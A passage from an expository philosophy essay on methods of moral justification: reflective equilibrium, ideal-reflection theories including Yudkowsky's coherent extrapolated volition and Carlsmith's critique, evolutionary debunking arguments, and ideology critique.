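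One of Knight's three replies is that considering rival principles, arguments and background theories is extremely likely to remove a judgement as bad as this one. That is plausible for most people, because they also believe that suffering is bad and that killing needs a justification. But the correction then depends on the quality of the person's other judgements. If these are nearly as strange, the arguments will have no better judgements to draw on.

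He also says that the method doesn't lead anyone to believe in random killing, since the person already believed in it before starting. This is true, but in saying so he concedes that someone can start with a terrible judgement, follow the method perfectly and still have it at the end. People usually turn to a method of moral inquiry because they worry that they started with mistakes, so it isn't enough that the method adds no new ones.

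Finally, Knight doubts that science would do any better with someone equally unreasonable. Suppose a man believes that God created fruit flies within the last 10,000 years, and that he has a religious duty to disregard any evidence against this. According to Knight, he could follow the best scientific procedures and still hold these views. Knight concludes that neither method guarantees reasonable beliefs, though each is more likely than its alternatives to produce them. The comparison isn't quite fair, because a scientist who disregards contrary evidence has broken a rule of science, whereas Kelly and McGrath's killer needn't have broken any rule of reflective equilibrium.

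T. M. Scanlon, another defender of the method, emphasizes what people do to their judgements after identifying them. They learn more about each judgement, try to find principles that would account for it, and may modify it as a result. He also denies that a person who has conscientiously reached an equilibrium must be justified in accepting it. When someone else's equilibrium differs from ours, he recommends working out where we diverged. We may have started with different judgements, considered different principles, or resolved a conflict differently, and at each point we can ask who made the better decision. If neither of us seems to have gone wrong, we may have to accept that two conflicting views are equally justified.

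This deals with the random killer more convincingly than Knight's replies do, because we can say that his starting judgement was a bad one. But it concedes Kelly and McGrath's main claim, that reaching reflective equilibrium isn't enough for justification. It also leaves us relying on our own moral judgement to decide which starting points are bad. An abolitionist who compared her reasoning with a slaveholder's would conclude that he had gone wrong at the start, and he would probably say the same about her. Philosophers have begun to use formal models of the method to study whether further reflection would correct a view like his or entrench it.

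### Whether the method is empty

Supporters of wide reflective equilibrium can respond to most criticisms by accepting them. If psychologists find that the order of cases affects philosophers' verdicts, someone using the method can add this to her background theories and trust some of her verdicts less. Joseph Raz complained in 1982 that this only returns us to ordinary philosophical argument about which theories and methods are best, so reflective equilibrium isn't a method. Peter Singer made a similar complaint in 2005. He doesn't object to a version wide enough to let people reject all their ordinary moral beliefs, but he thinks it is no longer distinctive, since even a philosopher who derived all of ethics from one indubitable truth would count as using it.

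Knight thinks Singer has confused being free to reject every ordinary belief with actually rejecting them all. Someone who took Singer's criticisms of our moral judgements seriously would probably give some of those judgements less weight and others more, and keep adjusting them to her principles. She wouldn't need to replace them with a truth nobody may question.

McPherson makes the complaint more precise by asking what people want from a method. Philosophers disagree about whether to trust judgements about far-fetched cases, and about whether a plausible general principle should take priority over a verdict on a single case. The answers affect their conclusions about right and wrong. For instance, giving general principles priority makes it much easier to defend consequentialism, the family of theories, including utilitarianism, that judge acts by their results. Wide reflective equilibrium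 requires people to consider all reasonable arguments, and there are reasonable arguments on both sides of these disputes, so using it gives people more to consider without resolving the disputes. The woman might wonder whether her verdict about the murderer should count for much, given that hardly anyone ever meets a murderer at the door. She can learn from the method only that she should weigh the arguments for and against counting it.

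Scanlon admits that the charge of emptiness is "largely correct". But he argues that the method still stops us from deciding in advance that some class of judgements or principles is already justified on another basis, and from excluding any class of considered judgements at the start. So a philosopher can't begin with axioms that she will never reconsider, or refuse to consider verdicts on particular cases. The woman therefore has to take her verdict about the murderer into account, although she may end up rejecting it.

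Scanlon also suggests that the apparent alternatives to the method are illusory, because people can consider the arguments for them as part of the process. McPherson replies that this doesn't make the alternatives part of the method. Some philosophers believe, for example, that self-evident axioms have a special authority whatever anyone thinks of them. Under reflective equilibrium, such axioms influence a person's conclusions only if she comes to accept them. These are different views about what justifies a moral belief, and Scanlon can't both point to the difference to avoid the charge of emptiness and deny that there are real alternatives.

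McPherson worries more that what remains of the method depends too much on how a person happens to think. He mentions a character of Parfit's who judges that pain is bad unless it will happen on a future Tuesday. He also imagines a man called Joe, who notices a conflict in his views about capital punishment and responds by forming a new belief about the moral value of art. Joe finds this change perfectly reasonable when he thinks about it, so it would pass if the only test of a revision were whether the person endorses it on reflection.

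Defenders could require people to start from reasonable judgements and revise them in reasonable ways. This would exclude Joe and the random killer, but almost anyone who thinks moral inquiry can succeed would accept a method described that way. They disagree about which judgements and revisions are reasonable, and they would have to settle that before they could use the method.

The objections about credibility and emptiness are difficult to answer together, because a rule that excludes unreasonable starting points requires an independent standard of what is reasonable. Scanlon's position seems the easiest to defend, since he treats the method as a way of organising moral inquiry and doesn't claim that reaching an equilibrium proves anything by itself. The woman still learned from the method that she couldn't condemn the doctor's lie and excuse her own without identifying a relevant difference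 between them. But she could have made her judgements consistent by excusing both lies, and she chose not to because she was surer of her judgement about the doctor.

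## The view that the standard is what people would accept after ideal reflection

The woman who brought her judgements about lying into agreement worked with the facts, patience and time she happened to have. She might have reached different conclusions if she had ever waited for bad news from a doctor, or had known how well her friend takes criticism. That suggests a more demanding standard than agreement among her present beliefs, namely what she would accept after idealised reflection, with full information, clear reasoning and time to think.

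This standard explains how people can be wrong about value even if nothing has value independently of what people care about. Suppose a slaveholder would be appalled by slavery if he fully understood what it is like to be a slave. His present approval is then a mistake by a standard that comes from him. This view avoids the main difficulty for defenders of moral intuition, which was to explain how feelings could detect moral facts unconnected with human attitudes.

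Realists can recommend reflection too, since jurors who know more tend to reach better verdicts, but they see it only as a way to find a truth that was already there. Most of the philosophers discussed below make the stronger claim that an act is right, or a life good for someone, *because* people would favour it after ideal reflection. Unlike realists, these philosophers can't say that everyone would be wrong if ideal reflection led them all to favour something terrible.

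### Who reflects, and under what conditions

Roderick Firth made the idea precise in *Ethical Absolutism and the Ideal Observer* (1952), proposing that to call an act right is to say that any ideal observer would feel a certain kind of approval towards it. This observer knows all the non-moral facts and can imagine them all vividly. She is disinterested, so she doesn't favour particular people, and dispassionate, so she feels no anger or affection towards them. She is also consistent, and otherwise a normal human being. If someone breaks a promise to meet a friend because it has started to rain, the observer imagines the friend's wait as vividly as the comfort of staying at home. Firth meant this as a definition of moral truth, so including moral facts in the observer's knowledge would have made it circular.

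Firth needs the observer to be otherwise normal to exclude a being that knows everything and favours nobody but cares nothing about suffering. But ordinary human psychology then helps determine what is right, and he has to say what counts as normal without relying on moral judgement.

Brandt, who denied that believing something makes it credible, wanted a test that used no moral intuitions. In *A Theory of the Good and the Right* he called it cognitive psychotherapy. A person repeatedly and vividly brings to mind the available information that bears on a desire, while nobody praises, blames or rewards her for the result. The desire is rational if it would survive this process or arise from it. Someone who wants to be a lawyer only because his parents beamed whenever he said so might lose the desire. Brandt limited the information to what the science and public evidence of the person's own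 time support, so the test requires much less than omniscience. He defined what is good in terms of rational desires, and a wrong act as one that breaks the moral code fully rational people would tend to support for a society they expected to live in all their lives. He offered both definitions as improvements on what people ordinarily mean.

Peter Railton's 1986 account is mainly about a person's good. He imagines a traveller called Lonnie who feels ill and wants a glass of milk, without realising that he is dehydrated and that milk will make him worse. A Lonnie with full and vivid information, who made no errors of reasoning, would want the actual Lonnie to want clear fluids. Railton asks what the informed person would want for his actual self because the two often need different things. A fully informed tourist has no use for a map, but she would want her ignorant self to buy one. To get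 from a person's good to what is morally right, Railton adds the requirement that everyone's interests count equally, which full information doesn't supply.

In *Dispositional Theories of Value* (1989), David Lewis defined a value, moral or not, as something we would be disposed to value under ideal conditions. He held that to value something is to want to want it, so an addict who craves a drug but wishes he didn't does not value it. The ideal condition is the fullest possible imaginative acquaintance with the thing being valued. Sobel points out in *Subjectivism and Idealization* (2009) that this requires completely accurate powers of imagination but not knowledge of every truth. Lewis also left room for relativism, since different groups might be disposed to value different things.

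Michael Smith tried to rule out that possibility in *The Moral Problem* (1994). His fully rational agents have no false beliefs and all the relevant true ones, and they deliberate correctly, which includes making their desires coherent and unified. Roughly, an act is right if all such agents would want people to do it in the circumstances. This definition of moral truth depends on convergence in a way that Lewis's theory doesn't. If fully rational people would want different things, there would be no moral facts of the kind Smith describes, and the error theorist would be correct.

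### Coherent extrapolated volition

Most of these theories don't explain how to combine people's conclusions when reflection leads them in different directions. The AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky proposed a way in *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004). He was asking what goal to give a machine far more capable than any human. He thought that any list of moral principles its programmers wrote would contain mistakes, and that the machine might enforce them forever. He suggested having it work out what humanity would want under better conditions.

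In Yudkowsky's simplest example, Fred wants a diamond and asks for box A, but the diamond is in box B. Yudkowsky uses "volition" for the sense in which Fred wants box B. For humanity as a whole, he asks what we would want "if we knew more, thought faster, were more the people we wished we were" and had grown up further together. Knowing more would correct Fred's mistake about the boxes. Thinking faster might help someone with an elaborate plan for getting a banana see a simpler one. Being more the person he wished he were would matter if Fred decided to kill Steve, saying that Steve is dangerous but really acting out of a hatred that he believes nobody should act on. Without the hatred, Fred would be horrified by the plan, so killing Steve isn't part of his volition. Yudkowsky includes growing up together because people form their values by living and arguing with others, and a forecast of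 what each would think alone in a padded cell would leave that out.

Yudkowsky expected such forecasts to be uncertain, and named three ways they could go badly. "Spread" is unpredictability about what a person would end up wanting. "Muddle" is self-contradiction, as when someone would reject a banana if he got one and complain if he didn't. "Distance" is how hard it would be to explain the result to the person as he is now, and it ranges from results he would readily agree with once he heard the explanation to results he would find incomprehensible.

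Wishes are coherent when many people's volitions strongly agree, with little spread or muddle, and no strong disagreement counters them. A strong, clear preference held by 10% of humanity might therefore outweigh a weak, muddled one held by 60%. Yudkowsky also thought it should take less agreement to prevent something than to bring it about. Suppose our distant future selves would probably attach huge value to cheesecake, for reasons we can't understand. That would probably justify stopping anyone from destroying the cheesecakes we have, but it may not justify filling people's lives with cheesecake. While still writing the paper, he began to doubt whether these rules belonged in the starting design, because a requirement to compromise might make it too hard to replace a bad set of rules with a better one.

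Where people's wishes diverge, the machine is supposed to leave options open and wait for people to decide. If humanity's wishes are too chaotic to extrapolate, the attempt should fail visibly and safely. In a later post, *What I Think, If Not Why*, Yudkowsky described the goal as finding what has the most coherent support across humanity's possible reflective equilibria.

Yudkowsky accepted that the result might be bad. If 80% of people would remain selfish after reflection, they might vote to disenfranchise the other 20%, or allow anyone with enough computing power to create innocent minds and torture them. He called this "a real possibility" and refused to rule it out in advance, because programmers who fixed the outcome would be imposing their own values. He thought that, at most, someone might inspect the predicted result and switch the machine off.

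As a proposal for a machine, coherent extrapolated volition is a procedure for making a decision that nobody should make alone. It isn't a definition of moral truth or of a person's good. Yudkowsky wrote that it would have "no moral authority" and that he would be under no obligation to change his opinions to match it. He did describe his own right answers as those he would give if he knew more and had grown up further with everyone else, which is much closer to Lewis. But the procedure could be a good one even if every theory in the previous section is false.

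### Why idealise at all

In *Why Idealize?* (2005), David Enoch asked what entitles someone who thinks value depends on our attitudes to ignore the attitudes we actually have. He gave the example of a watch, which is worth charging and cleaning because the time doesn't depend on the watch, and a well-kept watch is more likely to show it correctly. If the watch's reading determined the time, it would be right whatever it showed, and charging the battery would be pointless. Similarly, Enoch thought, it makes sense to improve someone's knowledge before trusting her desires if those desires track an independent truth about value. If they create that truth, her present desires should be as good a standard as any others.

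The obvious reason to idealise is that theories based on actual desires give absurd results, such as that milk is good for Lonnie. Enoch replied that idealising for this reason is ad hoc, because it adjusts the theory to match answers we already had. He also considered the argument that people already trust desires more when those desires are better informed. He thought the best explanation of this practice is that people believe, perhaps wrongly, in independent facts about value.

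Sobel answers that the point of the information is to give the person an accurate idea of what she is choosing. To find out which ice cream someone likes best, you might have her cleanse her palate between flavours, make sure she is equally hungry each time, and vary the order. These precautions improve the test, and you can design them without knowing or caring which flavour she will prefer. They help because there is a fact about what each flavour tastes like, which isn't a fact about value. Similarly, someone who longs to marry her high-school sweetheart, with whom she would be miserable, wants the marriage as she falsely imagines it. Sobel thinks an informed desire is more truly a desire for its object, and that this gives it more authority without any appeal to independent values.

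He also denies that a person's good must match her actual desires to be hers. Most people happily ask locals where to eat, and it would be odd to refuse because the resulting desire would not really be one's own.

Enoch rejected this defense in *Idealizing Still Not Off the Hook*. Sobel's answer seems convincing for ice cream and marriage, where a person mainly needs to know what an option would be like for her. Its support for definitions of moral truth is much less clear. Firth's observer is disinterested and dispassionate, and neither condition makes her forecasts more accurate. A slaveholder could know exactly how his slaves feel and still care more about his income. If we add impartiality to his ideal self because we think slavery is wrong, we are doing what Enoch objected to.

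Brandt can avoid Enoch's argument in a different way, because he was proposing a replacement for ordinary talk of value, not an account of what people already mean. According to Sobel, Enoch conceded that his argument does not count against theories of that kind. But someone who asks whether slavery is wrong can then ask why she should accept the replacement.

### Whether anyone could be fully informed

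Sobel's defence depends on the person having an accurate forecast of all her options, but he was one of several philosophers who had earlier doubted that anyone could have one. A man choosing between careers as a monk and a comedian would need to know what each life is like. Reading about them isn't enough, so he might have to live both. But what he learned in one life would change how he experienced the other. Sobel's own example, from 1994, was the first kiss. Someone who has already had many kisses can't find out what a different first kiss would have been like for her.

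We could imagine wiping her memory after each experience and restoring all the memories at the end. But suddenly recovering thousands of lives would itself be a very strange experience, and might well affect which life she preferred.

David Velleman had raised a different problem for Brandt in 1988. A person can vividly imagine the same facts in more than one way, and each way may move them differently. A surgeon can truthfully picture an operation as removing a tumour or as cutting open a sleeping man. Telling her to imagine the operation vividly doesn't settle which picture she should use or, if she uses both, how much weight to give each.

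In 1995 Connie Rosati questioned whether the informed person would still have any authority. To appreciate every life open to her, the informed person would have to be capable of both a monk's devotion and a comedian's irreverence, and she might become so unlike the original person that the original would have no reason to care what she thought.

These objections matter little for choices like whether to drink milk, which don't call for an adviser who has lived every possible life. They are more serious for a theory on which the informed person's preferences *are* the truth about what is good, because that theory requires such a person, with definite preferences, for every question that has an answer.

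### The coherent Caligula

Allan Gibbard imagined a version of the Roman emperor Caligula who wants above all to make other people suffer. This Caligula has all the facts, imagines his victims' pain perfectly, and reasons without error. None of this gives him any reason to stop, because their suffering is what he wants.

Sharon Street, who thinks all value depends on what valuers care about, calls characters like this "ideally coherent eccentrics" in her 2009 paper *In Defense of Future Tuesday Indifference*. Another is Parfit's man who doesn't mind pain on future Tuesdays. Street accepts that a truly coherent Caligula would have most reason to torture people, given what he cares about. She argues that this is hard to accept mainly because we picture a human being, who would have sympathies and doubts that conflict with his cruelty. A creature without any concerns an argument could appeal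 to would be more like an alien, and on her view we would still have excellent reasons to stop him.

Kelly and McGrath's random killer raised a similar worry about reflective equilibrium, but the question there was only whether the killer would be justified, while here it is whether Caligula would be right. Street can say that Caligula is right by his own standards and wrong by ours. Smith can't, because his definition requires all fully rational people to agree, and a single fully rational Caligula would break that agreement. Smith has to argue that wanting people to suffer is irrational, which is hard to show without assuming that suffering is bad. Firth can exclude Caligula as abnormal, and Railton can count his victims' interests against his, but neither being normal nor counting other people's interests is a matter of having information or thinking clearly.

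Few people are like Caligula. Most slaveholders presumably felt some sympathy for somebody, so a great deal of information and argument might have turned them against slavery. Whether it would have persuaded all of them depends on their psychology, and on Street's view the answer determines whether slavery was wrong by their own standards. Someone who is more confident that slavery was wrong than that every slaveholder was capable of seeing it has a reason to look for another theory.

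### Choosing among ways of reflecting

In 2021 the philosopher Joe Carlsmith, who had been inclined to accept this kind of view himself, argued that its defenders can't say which idealisation counts without relying on values they already hold. He imagines a novel that contains no falsehoods or errors of logic but reliably turns altruists into egoists. An altruist learns that it would convert her. If ideal reflection includes reading the novel, she should be an egoist. She now considers it a kind of brainwashing, but after reading it she would say that it had opened her eyes. A realist can ask which judgement is correct. But if ideal reflection is what makes a value correct, someone must first decide whether it includes reading the novel.

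The order of experiences can matter too, even if everyone agrees on which to include. Suppose a woman's strictness about promises runs from 0, for someone who would break a promise whenever it did slightly more good, to 100, for someone who would never break one. She starts at 50, and two experiences await her:

- She spends a month working in a clinic for very poor patients. This lowers her strictness by 20, unless it is already 60 or more. In that case she still feels the patients' need, but thinks of it as a temptation to let her friends down.
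- A friend breaks an important promise to her in order to help strangers. This raises her strictness by 20, unless it is already 40 or less. In that case she thinks her friend did the right thing.

| Order of experiences | Start | After the first | After the second |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clinic, then broken promise | 50 | 30 | 30 |
| Broken promise, then clinic | 50 | 70 | 70 |

Both versions of the woman have had the same two experiences. Repeating them would only move the versions further apart, to 10 and 90, because each is now affected only by the experience that pushes her further the way she has already gone. If she has promised to visit a friend and the clinic calls to say it is short of staff, she might go to the clinic at 30 but visit the friend at 70.

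Telling each version about the other may not help. The lenient one can say that the strict one became defensive after being hurt, and the strict one can say that the clinic made the lenient one careless about her friends. We could average the two and return to 50, but we would need a reason to think averaging is the right way to settle the question. Real people may not have thresholds this sharp, but the example requires only that the values a person has already formed affect what she learns from the next experience, which seems common enough.

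Carlsmith considers three ways to pick out the right procedure. One is to find a procedure that has special authority whatever anyone values, and full information is the most likely candidate. But the example shows that people can reach the same information by different routes and end up with different values. Carlsmith also doubts that he would recognise a fully informed version of himself. He imagines a descendant of his own mind with a brain the size of a galaxy, who wants to fill the world with patterns of light bouncing off tiny machines and can't explain why. He isn't sure that this larger mind knows better than he does whether to choose that world or one of happy puppies.

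Another approach is to use whatever procedure for reflection the person now favours. Yudkowsky's clause about the people we wish we were partly does this. However, people often have conflicting ideas about how to reflect, and on this approach they cannot be wrong about how to do it. A slaveholder might sincerely prefer to reflect with his Bible and his neighbours, and never to hear from a slave. He would then probably still accept slavery after reflecting, and he would have no further standard by which to criticise that result.

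The remaining option is to use the procedure he would favour if he were already idealised. This is circular, because we need to know how to idealise him before we can ask what he would favour. Yudkowsky had noticed the same problem, observing that you can't ask what definition of the invented word "flongy" you would choose if you were flongier, though he thought you could ask what definition of wisdom you would choose if you knew more. Requiring only that the idealised person approve of the procedure that produced him doesn't help, since a process that brainwashed someone into caring only about paperclips could easily leave him grateful for it.

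Carlsmith concludes that our possible idealised selves are better understood as advisers than as authorities. Someone who learns that he would become cruel under conditions he had thought ideal can treat that as a reason to reject the conditions. When he decides which adviser to trust, he is partly deciding what to value, and facts about his hypothetical selves don't settle that decision. That seems right about the hardest cases, but the idea of ideal reflection is still useful in ordinary ones. If you know you would stop wanting something once you learned a particular fact about it, you usually have a good reason to stop wanting it now.

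### Whether people would converge

This would matter little if nearly every reasonable procedure led to the same conclusions. Smith was hopeful that they would because moral argument has often produced agreement, for example about slavery. He thought the best explanation was that people were converging on moral truths. But war, law, trade and education also bring societies to agree, and they might have done so without anyone reasoning better than before.

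Professional philosophers have spent longer than most people reflecting on ethics, and they haven't converged on a theory. In the 2020 PhilPapers survey, the three main families of theory, based on consequences, duties and virtues, each attracted roughly a third of respondents. Philosophers are far from ideally informed, so this is weak evidence about where ideal reflection would lead, but it does count against the idea that a few more years of careful thought would produce agreement.

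In *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), one of the *Better Futures* essays from the research organisation Forethought, Fin Moorhouse and William MacAskill say they don't expect most people to come to see which future is best and be motivated to bring it about. Much of today's agreement is about things such as health and wealth, which are useful for almost any purpose, so it can hide disagreement about what those things are for. Two people may both want to cure malaria, one because she values pleasure and the other because he values human achievement. If they could design a whole civilisation, she might fill it with blissful minds that never do anything, and he might think that a waste. Moorhouse and MacAskill also point out that even if there is a moral truth, people might discover it and not care enough to act on it.

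They see more hope in compromise. People who want different things can often trade so that each gets most of what matters to them, although threats between groups could destroy much of the benefit. Such compromise doesn't require that reflection lead everyone to the same views, but it also doesn't show whose views were right.

Partial convergence is more likely. Carlsmith thinks hardly any of his plausible idealised selves would devote themselves to eating bricks or torturing cats, even if they disagreed about much else. Similarly, the lenient and strict versions of the woman both think it wrong to break a promise just because it has started to rain, since breaking it gains nothing of value. Present agreement about that case is therefore fairly good evidence of what people would accept under many kinds of reflection. Agreement about whether the clinic's need justifies breaking a promise would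 be much weaker evidence, because a different order of experiences could have reversed it.

A reader who replied to Carlsmith's essay objected to the argument that we can safely act as though reflection will converge, since no outcome is better than any other if it doesn't. The reader said this is true only for people who don't yet have firm values. An abolitionist who agreed to accept whatever a long process of reflection produced would be risking something she already cares about, and she would want to know a good deal about the process first.

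## The view that moral practice is poor evidence of moral truth

Some philosophers argue that what strikes people as wrong is poor evidence of what is wrong, because human evolution, their society and the people who held power in it all helped to shape those reactions. An abolitionist who refuses to make her opposition to slavery depend on the outcome of a long reflection trusts her conviction more than the reflection, but her conviction also came from a process, and she had even less say in it.

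People who think moral practice is poor evidence of moral truth have different reasons. Debunkers argue that people would hold their moral beliefs whether or not the beliefs were true. Critics of ideology argue that unjust societies teach their members not to see injustice, which discredits some people's judgements on some subjects. Error theorists argue that there are no moral truths for anything to be evidence of. These arguments don't form a single case, since critics of ideology are usually certain that slavery was wrong and error theorists can't agree.

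### Street's Darwinian dilemma

The best-known debunking argument comes from Street (2006), in *A Darwinian Dilemma for Realist Theories of Value*. She directs it at realism about value in general, which includes moral realism. It has four premises:

1. Natural selection has had an enormous influence on what people value.
2. Realists must say either that this influence is related to the truth about value or that it isn't.
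3. If it isn't, most of what people believe about value is probably mistaken.
4. If it is, our ancestors must have left more descendants because they could grasp truths about value, and there is a better scientific explanation of what happened.

Street concludes that realists have to choose between scepticism and bad science, and that we should give up realism instead.

Street supports the first premise with judgements that people make in nearly every culture, such as that we owe more to our own children than to strangers, and that we have reason to repay someone who treats us well. People could have believed the reverse, but creatures who harmed their benefactors and neglected their young would have left few descendants. Chimpanzees also seem inclined to help those who have groomed or fed them. She thinks we inherit a tendency to feel that help calls for help, which is cruder than a belief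 about repaying it, and that our considered beliefs would have been very different if such tendencies had been. If humans had evolved like lions, men might feel that circumstances often demanded killing another man's children. Condemning people who break promises fits her explanation well, since anyone who shuns unreliable partners loses less to them.

To explain the third premise, Street imagines someone who sets out for Bermuda and lets the wind and tides carry the boat. It might arrive, but only by luck. A realist may answer that people can correct their moral judgements by reasoning. Street replies that we can assess a moral judgement only by using other moral judgements, as defenders of reflective equilibrium agree. If natural selection distorted all of them, the judgements we used to correct others would be distorted too.

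The fourth premise depends on comparing two explanations. On the tracking account, our ancestors did better because they could detect truths about value. On what Street calls the adaptive link account, they did better because their judgements made them act in useful ways, much as a reflex pulls a hand away from a hot surface. It is much harder to see why noticing an independent moral truth would help someone survive than why noticing a fire would, since a moral truth can't physically harm anyone. The adaptive link account also explains why people so readily favour their own group over outsiders. A realist who thinks this favouritism is wrong can't explain it as the detection of a truth. *Rescuing Tracking Theories of Morality* (Artiga 2015) defends the tracking account and argues that the main objections to it fail, but most realists have responded in other ways.

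If Street is right, people would have come to condemn promise-breaking whether or not it was wrong in the realist's sense. The Bayes factor is then 1, so moral practice is no evidence of moral truths that don't depend on us. But Street thinks that what a person has reason to do depends on which of their values would survive scrutiny in light of their other values. On this view, breaking a bone is bad because we evolved to hate it and still hate it on reflection. Our present values are then good evidence of moral truth, because moral truth depends on them.

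### Whether a reply may assume a moral claim

Vavova (2014) argues in *Evolutionary Debunking of Moral Realism* that debunkers must provide evidence of error, as an optometrist does when he tells you, based on test results, that you are probably colour-blind. It would be foolish to ignore him, though most people ignore a sceptic who has done no tests and says only that their senses might be deceiving them. Street sometimes relies instead on the huge number of coherent value systems that people could have held, only a few of which could be right. That reasoning needs no facts about evolution, and it would count equally against everything else we believe.

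The claim that natural selection favours survival over truth also isn't enough to debunk our moral beliefs. It applies equally to our beliefs about tigers, but having true beliefs about tigers helped people survive. So the debunker needs a further premise, which Vavova calls Gap, that the moral beliefs which helped our ancestors reproduce differ from the true ones. Almost everyone accepts Gap, since hardly anyone thinks we have a duty to have as many children as possible.

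Some realists reply that the moral beliefs selection favoured overlap a good deal with the true ones, because both are connected to a third factor. In *The epistemological challenge to metanormative realism*, Enoch (2010) calls this a "pre-established harmony". On his account, selection pushed our ancestors towards beliefs that promoted survival, and survival is at least somewhat good, so those beliefs tend to be true even though nobody detected their truth. For David Copp, the third factor is the needs of societies, including the need for cooperation. If moral truth depends on which rules would let a society meet those needs, and selection favoured people who condemned cheats because this kept cooperation going, then condemning promise-breakers is probably correct.

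Skarsaune, in *Darwin and Moral Realism*, bases his version on pleasure and pain. Evolution led us to value food, company and our children's welfare largely by making us enjoy them. If pleasure is usually good for the person who feels it, most of what we came to value in this way is good, because we enjoy it. If pleasure isn't usually good and pain isn't usually bad, then many or most of our beliefs about value are false, but Skarsaune thinks everyone should accept that anyway. He adds that other evolved tendencies influence us less. For instance, Christian ethics rejects returning harm for harm, and most people he knows reject the idea that outsiders matter less.

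All these replies assume a claim about value. Vavova compares them to a patient who points at a chair and tells the optometrist that he can't be colour-blind because it is blue and looks blue to him. In reply, *Moral Lottery* (2011) likens the realist to a woman whose only reason for thinking she has won a lottery is that she entered it. Countless other systems of values would seem just as obviously right to the creatures who held them.

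The assumption makes a large difference. Suppose a realist thinks a typical evolved judgement has a 90% chance of being true if pain is usually bad, and a 10% chance if it isn't. If she may start out 99% sure that pain is usually bad, she should expect about 89% of these judgements to be true. If the debunker is entitled to make her set that belief aside and start at even odds, the figure falls to 50%.

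Vavova, in *The Limits of Rational Belief Revision*, turns this dispute into a dilemma for the debunker. If we may rely on some moral claims, we can use them to find and correct the errors that evolution introduced. If we may rely on none, we can't rely on Gap either, since it is partly a claim about what morality requires, and without Gap we have no evidence of error. Katzke, in *Debunking Debunking's Debunkers*, answers that Street needn't accept Gap herself, because realists accept it and that is enough to show that their beliefs undermine one another.

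Vavova also argues in the later paper that the debunker's argument threatens anyone, realist or not, who thinks morality involves more than reproduction. Katzke disagrees, because on Street's view evolution supplied the attitudes on which moral truth depends and so can't have distorted them. That seems right about Street's view, but it is less clear for theories that define moral truth by the attitudes of a heavily idealised observer, which might differ greatly from ours.

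Vavova points out that her dilemma shows only that we have no reason to think our moral beliefs mistaken, not that they are accurate. This may be enough for a person who wants to go on believing that she should keep her promises, but someone who wants to use other people's condemnation as evidence needs a positive reason to think they are less likely to condemn something permissible than something wrong. A realist can give such a reason only by assuming something about what is good. If she does, evolution gives her reason to put less weight on ordinary judgement about some subjects, such as what we owe outsiders, but not about many others.

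### Discrediting some intuitions and sparing others

Peter Singer and the psychologist Joshua Greene use debunking more selectively. Their favourite examples come from the trolley problem, in which a runaway trolley is about to kill five people. In one version, you can pull a switch to send it down another track, where it will kill one person. In another, you can stop it only by pushing a large man off a footbridge into its path. Most people think it is permissible to pull the switch but not to push the man, though either act would kill one person and save five.

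Greene and his colleagues had scanned people's brains as they considered dilemmas such as whether to kill one person to save five, and found more activity in areas associated with emotion when the harm was up close and personal. In *Ethics and Intuitions* (2005), Singer suggested that because people could kill one another only at close range for most of human history, we evolved a strong aversion to that sort of violence but no particular reaction to killing someone by flipping a switch. He thought it made no moral difference whether the method of killing was ancient or invented two centuries ago. He therefore recommended disregarding the aversion and keeping the judgement that five deaths are worse than one, which he attributed to reason.

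Greene has argued similarly that philosophers who defend strict duties are often finding reasons for what they already feel. This would count against Ross's conviction that we shouldn't break a promise to do very slightly more good. Singer and Greene would say that we recoil from promise-breaking because our ancestors needed reliable partners, and that this feeling is a poor guide when the difference in good is so small.

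The philosopher Selim Berker objected in 2009 that the brain scans and the evolutionary history add very little to Singer's argument. The argument depends on the premise that the difference between pushing a man and pulling a switch doesn't matter morally, which is itself a moral intuition. Someone who accepts this premise already has a reason to treat the two cases alike, while someone who thinks it is worse to use a man's body to stop a threat than to divert the threat will say that Singer has misdescribed the difference. Greene has since agreed that scientific findings support moral conclusions only when combined with moral assumptions.

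Singer also has to show that his argument doesn't discredit the intuitions he wants to keep. Natural selection can explain our belief that death and pain are bad at least as easily as it explains our dislike of pushing people. In 2012, he and Katarzyna de Lazari-Radek replied that natural selection can't explain the belief that a stranger's good matters as much as our own, because acting on that belief would have been a disadvantage. But people might have reached the belief by extending a sympathy that evolved for relatives and neighbours. And a belief that evolution can't explain could still be false.

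In later work Greene compares our automatic reactions to a camera's automatic settings, which work well in ordinary conditions. He thinks we should distrust these reactions mainly on unfamiliar problems, where evolution, culture and personal experience have not had a chance to adjust them. By that test, our reactions to everyday promise-breaking are among the more trustworthy. However, trial and error would have adjusted them to whatever helped people live together well, which makes them better moral evidence only if living together well matters morally. How much selective debunking lowers the weight of a particular intuition therefore depends on which moral assumptions we combine it with.

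### Ideology and the people who benefit from it

Moral judgment, which Greene compares to a camera, would be little help in a society that had shaped everyone's reactions to suit its rulers. The philosopher Sally Haslanger describes a culture as a set of shared tools for thinking and acting together, including concepts, stories and ideas about what goes with what. A culture becomes an ideology when these tools keep people from seeing what is valuable or help organise people unjustly.

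In a 2007 essay, Haslanger discusses a girl of about twelve who says that girls who wear crop-tops to school are cute and girls who wear tracksuits are dorks. Her parents disagree, but they can't point to a fact she has missed. Everyone at her school treats girls in tracksuits as dorks, and there may be nothing more to being a dork than that. The girl has judged correctly by the standards of her school's practice. Her parents need to persuade her that the practice is a bad way to rank girls.

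Practices can also make the beliefs that support them true. If a society teaches only its daughters to look after small children, women there will be better at it than men. This looks like a good reason to leave the children to women, and more observation of the same society would only confirm that women are better at it. People go wrong by overlooking that women are better because only they were taught.

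Charles Mills argued more broadly in *White Ignorance* (2007) that white supremacy had affected perception, concepts, memory and testimony together, although people normally use each of these to check the others. Settlers who thought of the inhabitants as savages saw inhabited land as empty. Schoolbooks later left out how the settlers had acquired it. People who remembered could have corrected the record, but many American courts had refused to let Black witnesses testify against white defendants. The judges in the earlier jury example shared a source of error by chance, whereas Mills describes a society that spreads one by design and excludes the judgments of the people most likely to be free of it.

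Alison Jaggar and Theresa Tobin extend the criticism to methods of moral reasoning. In articles published in 2013, they examined the German philosopher Jürgen Habermas's discourse ethics, which treats a rule as justified if everyone affected could accept it in a free and equal discussion. They argue that in a world of large inequalities, people who use this method can easily end up rationalising the claims of the more powerful, who tend to choose the vocabulary and whose way of arguing is the one that sounds reasonable. Jaggar and Tobin think that people with less power must actually be able to use a good method and that others must not be able to abuse it easily. They doubt that any single method will meet this standard in every setting. Reflective equilibrium and idealised reflection would have to meet the same standard.

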